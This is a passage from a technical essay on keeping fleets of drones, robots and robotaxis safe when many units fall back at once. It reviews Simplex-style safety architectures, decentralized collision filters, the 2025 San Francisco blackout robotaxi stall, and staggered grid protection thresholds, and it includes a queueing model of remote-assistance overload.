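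Each result comes from a single run with the scheme switched on. One successful run rules out only failure rates above 95%, at 95% confidence. The flocking run also satisfied two of the theorem's assumptions by construction, since the units sensed each other exactly and Mehmood and colleagues made sure the starting state was recoverable. The simulations show that the scheme can run and may interfere little with the mission, but the claim that it is safe rests on the proof.

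A follow-up, *Collision-Free 3D Flocking Using the Distributed Simplex Architecture* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2021), extended the flock to three dimensions. It again reported one 50-second run with the scheme on, in which eight units passed three box-shaped obstacles on the way to a target. They avoided all collisions and spent 7.8% of the time under the baseline controller.

The follow-up also gives a minimum sensing range, meant to ensure that nothing outside it can become a danger within one time step. The printed condition appears to be too weak, because it uses the top speed of one unit, 2.5 metres per second, whereas two units meeting head-on close at twice that. With the paper's 0.2-second step, the two units close 1 metre before either reacts and another 1.25 metres while braking, and they must stay 2 metres apart. They therefore need a sensing range of 4.25 metres, but have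 only 4. The run probably never tested this, because the whole flock was heading for the same target. With the 0.1-second step of the 2020 flocking simulation, the required range would be 3.75 metres, so 4 metres would be enough.

All these tests are simulations. The 2020 paper left a physical implementation and mixed fleets to future work. There has been little follow-up. Stony Brook University's record of the journal article, *A distributed simplex architecture for multi-agent systems*, lists 12 citations. In 2026 Giacomossi and colleagues still described using their version of Simplex in multi-agent systems as unexplored.

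### When the assumptions fail

**The scheme assumes that every unit runs it.** A drone with a failed motor, a passing helicopter or an opponent's drone will not do its half of the braking. If a drone has to do all the braking from a closing speed of 5 metres per second, it must start 4.5 metres away, which is beyond the 4-metre sensing radius in the flocking simulation. Planning for neighbours that don't cooperate would require longer-range sensors or a lower top speed.

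**Sensing is exact.** At that closing speed, the smallest recoverable gap is 3.25 metres, even if both drones brake. If they measure 4 metres but the true gap is more than 0.75 metres smaller, braking is already too late.

**Decisions are simultaneous.** The pair in the example started with some margin, so if one drone brakes immediately, the other can safely start about 0.37 seconds late, which is more than three control cycles. A pair at the edge of the recoverable set can tolerate no delay.

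**The start is recoverable.** The induction needs a recoverable state as its first step, and needs one again whenever a drone joins the fleet or an assumption briefly fails. If a gust pushes two drones into an unrecoverable state, the theorem guarantees nothing about what follows.

The hardest assumption to check is that a permitted action always exists, because it can fail even when every drone is working properly. For example, three drones might be in a line, with the middle one hovering and the outer two each approaching it at 2.5 metres per second from 2.8 metres away. Each pair is recoverable on its own. With the same values as before, each pair must accelerate apart at a combined 4.56 m/s². The middle drone's half of that is 2.28 m/s² away from each neighbour, but it can't accelerate in both directions at once. A tenth of a second earlier, at 3.05 metres, the 2020 switching rule would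 not have triggered for any of the three.

The journal version adds a switching condition. Each unit measures how much room its constraints leave it, and falls back when that room gets too small. This should make dead ends rarer, but the theorem still assumes that a solution exists. The new condition can also trigger fallbacks in a crowd, where a fallback is most likely to affect a neighbour.

A common trigger can break several assumptions at once. Jamming that makes forty drones fall back may also degrade the position estimates they need to avoid each other and disturb the clock signal that synchronizes their decisions. The designer therefore has to check the assumptions under the conditions of each common trigger, because assumptions that hold in normal flight may fail in a mass fallback.

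### Checking a stored plan for the whole group

Distributed Simplex needs a baseline controller verified in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement. Hobbs and colleagues describe the general approach as a separate school of runtime assurance, in which the vehicle can always revert to the last safe trajectory it computed.

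In each cycle, the advanced controller proposes a command. The baseline controller, which may be an unverified neural network, adds further commands that should bring the system to safety. The decision module simulates the entire sequence. If the system stays within the limits and ends in a state that is safe indefinitely, the module stores the sequence and executes the first command. Otherwise, the module discards the sequence and continues with the one it stored earlier.

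The system is provably safe because it starts with a sequence that is safe forever, and the module only replaces one such sequence with another. A second theorem guarantees that the advanced controller keeps full control if its commands are always recoverable and the other two components are optimal. This theorem is needed because the safety proof would also hold for a module that rejected every proposal.

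The larger case study uses simulated F-16s spaced evenly around a circle and flying towards its centre at 807 feet per second. The advanced controller sends each aircraft straight across. The baseline controller is a set of neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Most analysis of ACAS Xu has covered encounters between two aircraft, so Mehmood and colleagues had each aircraft run the networks against every other aircraft and follow the advice for the closest one.

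| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

The decision module required 1,500 feet. With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but Black-Box Simplex let the aircraft fly much closer to their intended routes. With 15, the aircraft went around each other as if on a roundabout, although nobody had programmed them to do so.

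The module helps a fleet by checking the units' recoveries against one another, so they are compatible before any unit needs them. But the recoveries are also shared, so one unsafe pair can make the whole fleet fall back. In a case study with seven robots, the module rejected a plan because two robots' paths crossed, and all seven reverted to the stored plan. A later journal version, *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance*, makes switching less disruptive by blending the two controllers' commands.

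The check also has to be fast enough to keep up with the system, which makes a decision every two seconds. On a laptop, the F-16 model ran about 55 times faster than real time per aircraft. An aircraft needs nearly a minute to reach the centre of the largest circle. If a plan had to cover that minute, simulating 15 aircraft one after another would take about 16 seconds. Faster code or parallel processors could bring that under two seconds. If the check is late, the aircraft stay safe on their stored plan, which at the start is to fly in circles indefinitely.

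The proof also relies on an accurate model of every vehicle. When sensors are uncertain or there are disturbances, the module has to compute all the states the group could reach. The computation took about two milliseconds for seven robots with simple dynamics. Mehmood and colleagues did not report the same test for the F-16s.

### Dividing the work unequally

In the line of three drones, the difficulty comes from splitting each pair's constraint equally between its two drones. If each outer drone braked at 4.56 m/s² and the middle one stayed still, both pairs would satisfy their constraints. Several recently proposed methods search for unequal splits like this one.

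*Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters* (Autenrieb and Spiller, 2025) uses an auction to decide which unit in each pair enforces their shared constraint. Each unit's bid is how far it would have to depart from its intended acceleration to satisfy the constraint. The lower bidder enforces the constraint, and the other drops it. A unit that would exceed its acceleration limit bids infinity, and if both do, both enforce the constraint until one can satisfy it within its limit. Each unit ends up with fewer constraints, so its constraints should conflict less often.

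However, the auction does not reliably find the right division, because each bid is calculated for one constraint alone. In the line of three drones, if none intends to accelerate, all the bids are equal, and the auction could make the middle drone responsible for its left neighbour. The middle drone would then accelerate towards its right neighbour.

A more serious problem is that the responsible unit may assume cooperation from a neighbour that the auction has just released from the constraint. In the basic filter, a unit with a working radio link assumes that its neighbour will mirror its avoidance manoeuvre. Unless the responsible unit plans for a neighbour that does nothing, or even accelerates towards it, it will make only half of the necessary manoeuvre, and neither unit will make the rest. Autenrieb and Spiller do not specify which estimate of the neighbour's action to use here, so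 an implementer has to choose one.

They simulated three, eight and twenty units in a six-metre square and report that the units stayed safe, but they give no separation distances or failure counts. The auction also depends on radio. Giacomossi and colleagues criticise swarm recovery schemes for assuming that a degraded unit can still negotiate reliably, and that criticism applies to the auction too. The equal-halves rule is cruder, but drones can follow it without radio.

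### Relaxing some constraints

If the three drones are only 2.5 metres apart, no division of the work is enough. Each pair now needs a combined 7.76 m/s², but the outer drones can supply only 5 each, and the middle drone can't help one pair without hurting the other. Yet each pair is still recoverable on its own. Researchers call this the leaky corner problem, in which several pairwise safe sets overlap in a region that is not safe for the group.

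One response is to let the filter violate the less urgent constraints. *Decentralized CBF-based Safety Filters for Collision Avoidance of Cooperative Missile Systems* (Autenrieb and Spiller, 2025) gives each constraint a penalised slack variable, which measures how far the missile may violate it. The penalty is higher for neighbours that are close or approaching fast, so the filter relaxes the constraints for distant neighbours first. A solution then always exists, but Autenrieb and Spiller acknowledge that the guarantee no longer covers pairs whose constraints have been relaxed.

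Two missiles may also rank their shared constraint differently. Missile A may give top priority to avoiding B, while B prioritises avoiding C and relaxes its constraint towards A. If A's controller still assumes that B will mirror its manoeuvre, the situation is the same as in the braking example when only one side brakes.

The published test is a single three-on-three interception. Two missiles collided after 6.43 seconds without the filter, while all three reached their targets with it. The third missile was far from the other two, so the run seems to have involved only one critical pair and would not have tested the relaxation.

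When the link to a neighbour fails, the filter treats that neighbour as coasting rather than helping to avoid a collision, which doubles the acceleration it requires of its own missile. Jamming could therefore make every close pair manoeuvre harder at the same moment. This is the safe choice for an isolated pair, but in a dense group it disturbs nearby missiles more.

In *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026) keep the slack but prove an upper bound on it. They enlarge the safety margin by that amount, so that even the relaxed constraints keep the robots within the original limits. Some slack remains however heavily the designer penalises it, because the robots have limited braking. A fleet that uses this method needs extra spacing to get the guarantee. The evidence consists of proofs and simulations.

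*Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (2025) reports the only hardware experiments in this group of work, using palm-sized research drones called Crazyflies. The method estimates which regions could contain conflicting constraints and trains the advanced controller to stay out of them. This makes conflicts less frequent without making the safety layer more cautious. But the trained controller is the unverified part of the system, and a shared trigger may disable it just when the drones converge.

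### Filters that plan for the worst neighbour

Lederer, Noorani and Krause (2025) make the opposite assumption in *Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems*. Each unit first looks for an action that keeps the group safe whatever the others do. If even one unit finds such an action, the safety condition holds for the whole group. A unit that finds none stays close to a safe policy the group learned in advance. The units share equally a fixed margin for deviating from that policy, so in theory each unit has less freedom as the group grows.

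The second stage is safe only if all the units use it together. The switching logic ensures this without negotiation, because the second stage is needed only when every unit has failed to find a worst-case action. The correlated fallback is therefore part of the safety argument, so a designer who staggered the switching to spread out the load could invalidate the proof.

The guarantee is a lower bound on the probability of staying safe for a given number of steps. It depends on a robustness parameter ε, which Lederer and colleagues set to zero in their experiments. At that value, the bound is zero for anything longer than one step. The evidence for safety in the tested settings therefore comes from the simulations, whose results were averaged over 10 or 20 runs. In the collision tests with two to four units, violations became more frequent as units were added. Lederer and colleagues consider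 the method limited to small groups because every unit must know the state of all the others and the worst-case calculation grows quickly with group size.

### Safe but stuck

A filter that only forbids dangerous actions can bring a group to a standstill. When two robots meet in a corridor, for example, their filters stop both from advancing, and nothing makes either one back up. This deadlock satisfies every collision constraint, but for hovering drones it is safe only as long as their batteries last.

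*Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (2025) uses an indicator function to detect when a group needs help, then adds a deadlock-resolution objective to the controller. Rostomyan and colleagues instead use a yielding matrix, which specifies how strongly each robot gives way to each other robot, and derive conditions under which deadlocks cannot occur.

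Symmetry is a particular problem for fleets of identical drones. *LIVEPOINT* (2025) resolves deadlocks by slightly changing a robot's velocity, and its theorem guarantees a unique solution if no two robots have the same velocity. Forty drones that have all fallen back to a hover, or to the same return speed, nearly violate that condition, although sensor noise will usually keep their velocities from matching exactly.

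*A Predictive Cooperative Collision Avoidance for Multi-Robot Systems Using Control Barrier Function* (2025) assumes that the robots have enough room to avoid each other. Drones spread over a search area probably have that room, but the assumption becomes doubtful when they all return to the same landing site.

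## Checking what a fleet-wide fallback overloads

If thirty drones return home at once, they can avoid colliding on the way, but some may still run out of battery and crash while waiting to land. If the landing site takes two drones a minute, the last one waits about fifteen minutes. A drone that arrives with ten minutes of battery will land safely if it is among the first twenty in the queue, but not if it is twenty-fifth. Its monitor measures the battery but not the queue, so it classifies the drone as recoverable in both cases.

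Whether a state is recoverable can therefore depend on how many other units have fallen back.

| Fallback | What one unit needs | What can happen when many need it |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | A landing slot | Batteries run out in the queue |
| Hold position in the air | A block of airspace | Later arrivals have nowhere to wait |
| Stop and ask an operator | A minute of the operator's time | Vehicles wait wherever they stopped |
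| Stop in the road | Room for others to pass | Stopped vehicles block traffic, including the crews sent to move them |
| Send video to a remote helper | A share of the radio channel | Pictures arrive late or not at all |
| Idle at sea | A tow | Towing takes all night |

A remedy for one row may not help with another. For example, fixed altitude corridors keep returning drones apart but don't shorten the queue at the landing site.

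### The San Francisco blackout

The most detailed public record of such an overload concerns robotaxis. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. The utility said the main outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later, according to Smart Cities Dive. Waymo (2026), which runs robotaxis in the city, told the state regulator in a filing that 829 of its vehicles were in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

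A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. In some cases it also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for the answer. Waymo doesn't describe this as a Simplex architecture, but the wait serves as a fallback, and the blackout was a shared trigger for it across cars. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

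At about 5 p.m. the requests began to far exceed their usual volume. Answers slowed, and some cars stood at intersections waiting for them. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to an active fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m., told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It resumed service in most of the city the next day.

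Waymo had already started recalling cars at about 3 p.m., because the blackout that hit the streets had also cut power to some of the company facilities that the fleet depended on.

Waymo's records are the best evidence for this sequence, but they are weaker evidence of the problem's scale. The filing reports 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, over 96% of which ended with the car driving on by itself. That is a count of stops, but SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote in its summary of a city hearing that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, which is impossible if only 829 were in the area. The count also includes stops in ordinary congestion, and it treats a two-minute stop the same as a fifty-minute one. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic.

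SFCTA lists at least 63 cars that someone had to retrieve manually, which fits the remaining 4% of stops. The city's evidence shows that three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, as The Voice of San Francisco reported from the hearing. Waymo attributed the slow answers to the same surge in requests, so the surge also overloaded the hotline when dispatchers needed it to get the cars moved.

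Waymo says its cars had no notable difficulty in the first hours, but the city's director of emergency management told the hearing that problems started almost immediately. *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?*, an article from the San Francisco Standard, counts 20 complaints to the city's helpline between 4:30 p.m. and just after 10 p.m. It also mentions one made 15 minutes after the fire department was called to the substation. Probably a few cars got stuck early and the mass stall came later. The city's agencies concede in San Francisco's filing that their records can't give a comprehensive view.

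Independent critics offered explanations, but without access to Waymo's logs. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars had trouble. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggested that a poorly managed queue of requests could cause longer delays than a shortage of assistants alone, though he labelled this as speculation. He also noticed in the pictures that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the assistants might have had to free particular cars first.

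Smith also criticizes SAE J3016, the engineering standard for automated driving, which uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a car should reach when it can't continue its trip. He has argued for four years that the term needs a minimum requirement, citing cars stopped in active lanes. A designer who finds such a stop tolerable for one car should check whether it is still tolerable when fifty cars stop at once.

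### How the queue builds up

A small model shows why an overload like this can appear suddenly. The numbers are illustrative and are not Waymo's.

Suppose a fleet has 500 vehicles and 20 operators, and each request takes one operator a minute, so the operators can clear 20 requests a minute. A vehicle that asks for help stops until it gets an answer. On a normal day, each vehicle asks once in every 50 minutes of driving, which makes about 10 requests a minute, half of what the operators can handle. About ten vehicles are stopped at any moment, and operators are already helping nearly all of them.

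In a blackout, each moving vehicle sends a request once every 10 minutes. If all 500 kept moving, they would send 50 requests a minute, but only 20 a minute can be answered, so a queue forms. Stopped vehicles send no new requests, so the queue levels off when 200 vehicles are still moving and sending 20 requests a minute. The other 300 are stopped, and at 20 answers a minute each waits 15 minutes.

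In general, let N be the number of vehicles, μ the number of requests the operators clear per minute, and T the minutes of driving between one vehicle's requests. Once T is below N/μ, which is 25 minutes here,

vehicles stopped = N − μT

wait = N/μ − T

| Driving time between requests | Vehicles stopped | Time each is stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 50 minutes | about 10 | 1 minute |
| 30 minutes | about 17 | 1 minute |
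| 20 minutes | about 100 | 5 minutes |
| 10 minutes | about 300 | 15 minutes |
| 5 minutes | about 400 | 20 minutes |

Between 50 and 30 minutes, the operators go from half busy to four-fifths busy, but almost nothing visible changes. The number of stopped vehicles therefore gives a manager little warning, and the rate of requests is a better measure to watch. Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals.

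The queue also forms quickly. If the interval suddenly drops from 50 minutes to 10, about 190 vehicles have stopped after ten minutes and about 285 after half an hour. In San Francisco, 55 minutes passed between the marked rise in requests and the suspension of service, which is long enough for the queue in the model to reach nearly its full size. When the lights come back on and the interval returns to 50 minutes, the operators need about 23 minutes to clear the backlog.

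By the formula, doubling the number of operators cuts the stopped vehicles from 300 to 100, and so does halving how often each vehicle requests help. Waymo chose the second option and can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and should reduce their requests. It can also withdraw vehicles, and with fewer than 200 in the area, no lasting queue would form. This supports Koopman's view that suspending service early matters, because a car that is still moving can park without help.

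Vehicles that block each other lengthen the delays. If a quarter of the operators' answers go to vehicles that are blocked by another vehicle and have to ask again later, the operators release only 15 vehicles a minute. The number of stopped vehicles then rises to 350, and each is stopped for about 23 minutes. Smith's "spiraling delays" could arise this way without any loss of staff.

Applying the model to a real company requires the number of vehicles per remote assistant, the time each request takes, and the interval between requests. Outsiders have only some of this information. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 vehicles, compared with one for every 25 in the model. The other two numbers are missing, and without them the ratio doesn't show whether 70 assistants are enough. For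 *Remote Back Seat Operators*, Senator Edward J. Markey's staff asked seven companies, including Waymo, how often their remote assistants intervene, and all seven refused to answer.

A worldwide pool of remote assistants has an advantage in a local blackout because they can turn to the affected city while other cities are quiet, but that advantage disappears if a faulty software update makes the cars in every city ask for help at once.

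### Stalls in other fleets

Other mass stops confirm that the problem isn't peculiar to one company, although their causes are less well documented.

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). At least 100 vehicles stopped, according to a traffic police officer cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). That is perhaps a tenth of the more than 1,000 vehicles Apollo Go had in the city.

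*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger stuck on an elevated section of a ring road. The police reported no injuries, but videos showed other cars rear-ending stopped robotaxis. Another passenger needed half an hour to reach customer support (ForkLog, 2026, *Apollo Go robotaxi malfunction leads to road accidents*). China then stopped issuing new robotaxi licences (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). It is well established that the robotaxis stopped, but the police's preliminary explanation, "system failure", could mean either that they followed a shared switching rule or that they broke down together.

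In May 2025, the US Navy was launching 30 drone boats off California when more than a dozen rejected their inputs and automatically idled. The idle boats became a potential hazard to other vessels, so crews worked overnight, towing boats to shore until 9 a.m. The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) describes the incident, and Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* quotes that account at length. The figure of more than a dozen comes from The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*.

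The boats ran Lattice, autonomy software from the defence company Anduril. In a follow-up report, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected the software configuration immediately. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Anduril wrote in a blog post responding to the coverage, "We do fail … a lot". Automatic idling sounds like a designed fallback, and it is reasonable for one boat in open water, but a dozen or more idling boats also need enough towing crews and enough empty sea.

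In another Navy test off California, in July 2025, one drone boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix the software, a second hit the stalled boat's side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters reporter Jeans obtained videos of the collision. Rival companies Saronic and BlackSea made the boats. A person with direct knowledge attributed this accident and an earlier one to software failures combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment.

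Only one boat stalled, so this was not a mass fallback, but it shows that a stopped boat is safe only if the others avoid it. If a dozen boats idle in a busy formation, the rest need to recognise all of them as obstacles.

In August 2025, a global failure of the Starlink satellite network left two dozen Navy drone boats adrift and out of contact for almost an hour. *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon's growing reliance on SpaceX* (Jeans, Reuters) cites internal Navy documents and a person familiar with the matter. The outage was a common trigger, but a test in April 2025 is a clearer case of overload. Starlink struggled to provide a solid connection in that test because controlling several boats and flying drones used so much data. Reuters quotes the Navy's safety report as noting limitations "under multiple-vehicle load", so a test with one boat might well have missed the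 problem.

### Testing with the whole fleet

The designer should take one trigger from the list of common triggers and apply it to every unit in a simulated fleet at once, because most of these problems would not appear in a test that makes one unit fall back at a time. For each shared resource, the simulation records the demand minute by minute, the peak, and the longest time any unit waited. The designer then compares that time with the longest acceptable wait. For a drone above a landing site, the limit is how long its battery will last. For a car in a traffic lane, it might be the time before an ambulance is likely to need the road.

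The test has to apply the trigger to the resources the fallback relies on as well as to the vehicles. A simulated blackout that turns off the traffic lights but leaves the depots fully powered would have missed part of what happened to Waymo. Jamming that sends drones home may also cut the link operators would use to help them.

The simulation must include as many units as the real fleet will have. In the queue model, 100 vehicles with the same operators would send only 10 requests a minute during the blackout, and there would be almost no queue. The company could reasonably conclude that its procedure worked, then grow to 500 vehicles and find 300 of them stopped in the next blackout. Waymo's confirmation checks similarly worked in smaller outages when the fleet was smaller.

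A designer who can't provide for the whole fleet can set capacity using the estimates of how many units will fall back together. In the earlier example from Vasicek's formula, about 31 of 100 drones fall back at once in a once-in-a-thousand-hours event. A landing site that takes two drones a minute needs about 16 minutes to land them. If the failed relay sends back all 100, the site needs 50 minutes, which is longer than many small drones can fly on a full battery. For that trigger, the operator needs more landing sites or a different fallback.

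The test should continue until the fleet is back at work, because recovery creates a second peak in demand. If every unit resumes at once, they all need take-off slots, chargers or operator checks together. The trigger may also come and go. If satellite positioning returns for a minute and then fails again, the whole fleet could take off and turn back, a fleet-wide form of chattering. Bringing vehicles back in waves, as Waymo did, spreads the demand, but the test has to show how large a wave the resources can handle.

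A simulation won't show how people respond, so the operator also needs live drills. Someone should call the emergency hotline during the drill and measure how long it takes to get an answer. Smith and Matt Wansley have called for planning that covers overwhelmed remote assistants and retrieval crews, loss of communications, and roads blocked by automated vehicles. They want local officials involved because those officials know local conditions well but have little power over the companies.

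### Monitoring limits that apply to the whole fleet

Operators need a way to detect in service when the fleet as a whole exceeds a limit. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* proposes a monitor on each platform, one for each squad and one for the whole mission.

In one of its simulated scenarios, each platform may transmit up to 500 bytes and the swarm as a whole may transmit 900. If four platforms each send 300 bytes, they all pass their own checks, but the total is 1,200, and only the mission monitor can detect the excess. In another scenario, several drones each have permission to enter a zone but together exceed the number allowed inside. A landing site or a shared radio channel has the same kind of limit.

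Jamming that causes a mass fallback may also block the messages such a monitor needs. The proposed monitor reports "unknown" when messages are missing, because treating silence as a sign of safety would produce an all-clear in the worst cases. Numbered messages reveal when one is missing, and a clock at the mission's base, which keeps running even if every platform is lost, reveals when a platform has gone silent.

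The evaluation covered four scenarios under three conditions: no fault, one lost report and one jammed platform. An ordinary central monitor wrongly gave the all-clear in 9 of 18 cases, while the proposed one never did. In another 500 randomised missions, each with one lost report, the ordinary monitor missed the violation every time and the proposed one never silently cleared it. Checking a swarm of 1,000 platforms took 1.2 milliseconds, so the calculation itself should not be a bottleneck.

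These results come from simulation, and a full proof of the method is still future work. The violations were planted, and most involved an attacker who splits a forbidden task among several platforms, so the results support monitoring for overload only by analogy. The argument for the method's soundness covers violations that no later report can undo, such as too many bytes sent within a given period. But a delayed report that a unit has recovered would lower the number of units currently in fallback, so a monitor for that number would need its own analysis.

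The main fault tests also dropped only one report or silenced only one platform at a time. A designer who wants to use such a monitor during a mass fallback should jam the whole simulated fleet at once. The correct result for most queries will then be "unknown", and the operator needs to decide beforehand how to respond to that result.

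## Designing switching rules that do not fire together

A designer can try to stop the drones from all switching at once instead of building enough landing sites for a mass return. The best-documented attempts come from power grids, where hundreds of thousands of devices can share one protection threshold. A solar plant that disconnects from an abnormal grid behaves much like a drone in fallback. The grid can lose one plant without harm but may fail if they all disconnect together.

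### The German 50.2 Hz problem

A grid's frequency rises when generators supply more power than customers use, and falls when they supply less. Europe's grid runs at 50 Hz. Döring, a consultant at Ecofys, explains that German rules from 2005 and 2006 required generators on the low-voltage network to switch off immediately if the frequency reached 50.2 Hz. Solar power was negligible then, but by mid-2012 Germany had about 31 GW of it, around 70% on the low-voltage network.

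The frequency in Germany had already reached 50.2 Hz twice, during the Italian blackout of 2003 and a European grid failure in 2006. The German economics ministry (BMWi) estimates in *Grid-related ancillary services* that about 9 GW of solar capacity would have shut down abruptly under unfavourable conditions. Döring's worst case was about 14 GW. The European grid could cope with a sudden loss of 3 GW, so a modest surplus of power could have turned into a shortage too large to handle.

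New plants had to use different settings from January 2012. The old ones needed a retrofit, which FNN, a German forum on grid technology, estimated would cost 65 to 175 million euros in its *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011). Waymo could change its cars' behaviour with a software update, but technicians had to visit most of the solar plants, at a rate of 8,500 to 11,000 a month. The government set deadlines up to the end of 2014. The programme fell behind because it involved so many network operators, owners, installers and manufacturers, according to pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014). It eventually covered about 500,000 plants with a total capacity of 14.5 GW.

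The legal basis, Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Systemstabilitätsverordnung* (2012), has plants reduce their output gradually as the frequency rises, where their inverters allow it. With the usual settings, a plant cuts its output by 20% at 50.7 Hz. Inverters that can only switch on or off get staggered thresholds, such as 50.3, 50.4 and so on up to 51.0 Hz. The ordinance requires the thresholds to be spread evenly over the affected capacity in each grid control area.

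If 9 GW were spread evenly over eight thresholds, about 1.1 GW would disconnect at each, well within the 3 GW reserve. Each group that disconnects also reduces the surplus, so the frequency may never reach the later thresholds.

Other countries did less, and about 12 GW of plants across continental Europe were still set to disconnect at 50.2 Hz, according to Döring, Beier and colleagues (2018) in *Einordnung des Verhaltens dezentraler Erzeugungsanlagen bei Frequenzabweichungen*, a study for the German government. One of its simulations combines low demand with strong sunshine and begins when a failed export line leaves a 2 GW surplus. At 50.2 Hz, nearly 6 GW of plants disconnect. The frequency then falls below 49.8 Hz, where other plants' protection reacts. Twelve seconds after the line fails, the frequency falls below 49.5 Hz and the disconnections reach nearly 17 GW. Only cutting off whole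 areas of customers could then save the grid. Döring and colleagues chose this combination of low demand and strong sunshine deliberately, and it did not occur in the year of hourly data they used for their other simulations.

### Different thresholds

A drone fleet could copy the German remedy. Suppose every drone lands when its estimated position error reaches 10 metres. The designer could instead give the drones different thresholds between 6 and 10 metres. If 10 metres was already the latest safe point, the thresholds can only be lowered, so the drones will fall back more often on average. The operator can rotate the strictest thresholds among the drones so that the same ones don't always lose the most flying time.

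Spreading the thresholds works only if the triggering signal changes gradually. Jamming can make a good position estimate useless within a second, and the drones then cross their thresholds almost together. Even on the grid, Döring and colleagues call the effect of the spread thresholds unclear, because the rules don't define how quickly each plant must react. If the frequency rises past several thresholds before the first plants respond, too many will disconnect.

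Spreading the thresholds can also backfire when each fallback worsens the condition that triggers it. Disconnecting a generator helps the grid when frequency is high but deepens the power shortage when frequency is low, so with spread thresholds each low-frequency disconnection could trigger the next. The ordinance therefore gives the solar plants one common lower threshold of 47.5 Hz, far below the normal operating frequency.

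Döring and colleagues show how such a cascade develops by simulating the loss of a 3 GW power station in every hour of a year. In 341 of those hours the frequency fell below 49 Hz, where operators start cutting off customers. Plants that disconnected between 49.8 and 49.5 Hz pulled the frequency down to 49.5 Hz, where a much larger group, about 13 GW, was set to disconnect. Retrofitting 3 GW of the plants that disconnected first, on top of the programmes already planned, kept the frequency above 49 Hz in every hour.

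When drones share a crowded radio channel, one drone's fallback can make the others either less or more likely to switch. If the fallback is to stop transmitting, it reduces the load on the channel, and giving the drones different thresholds will limit how many others follow. If the fallback is to send video to a remote helper, it adds to the load and may push the next drone over its threshold. In that case, the designer should set every threshold as far from normal conditions as safety allows.

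### Data centres that disconnected together

In July 2024, about 1,500 MW of demand suddenly dropped off the grid after a fault on a 230 kV line in Virginia. *Incident Review*, from the North American grid reliability authority NERC, found that all of it came from data centres. *Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025) counts about 60 connection points at 25 to 30 substations, with losses of 2 to 85 MW each. According to Power Magazine, the customers' own protection disconnected them, following the customers' settings. The utility's equipment did not disconnect any of them.

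Six short faults occurred in succession, each lasting between 42 and 66 milliseconds, and the voltage dropped to between 25% and 40% of normal. Most of the lost demand, about 1.26 GW, disconnected from the grid at the third dip and stayed off for hours. Bauer (2025), in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, calls the logic "3 strikes you're out". The protection counts the dips and keeps the data centre on backup power after the third. This makes sense for one data centre because it avoids repeated transfers between two supplies, but data centres with the same limit all stay on backup power after the same dip.

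Giving the centres different voltage thresholds would probably have helped little, because the voltage fell so far and fast. Varying the number of dips that made each centre disconnect might have worked better. If the centres had used counts from three to eight in equal numbers, a sixth of them would have disconnected at each dip from the third to the sixth, and a third would have stayed connected. Centres with higher counts would have needed equipment that could tolerate the extra dips.

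The grid survived, and its frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz, against a normal 60 Hz. But PJM, which operates the regional grid, recorded another loss of about 1,500 MW in February 2025 and has since had a larger one, which Power Magazine puts at 3 GW. PJM's Emanuel Bernabeu said the data centres should have stayed connected because the grid had cleared the fault normally.

### Hysteresis and minimum dwell time

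Hysteresis and minimum dwell times both reduce chattering, which is rapid switching back and forth between modes. With hysteresis, a unit needs a clearer signal to return to its old mode than it needed to leave. A minimum dwell time keeps the unit in its new mode for a set period.

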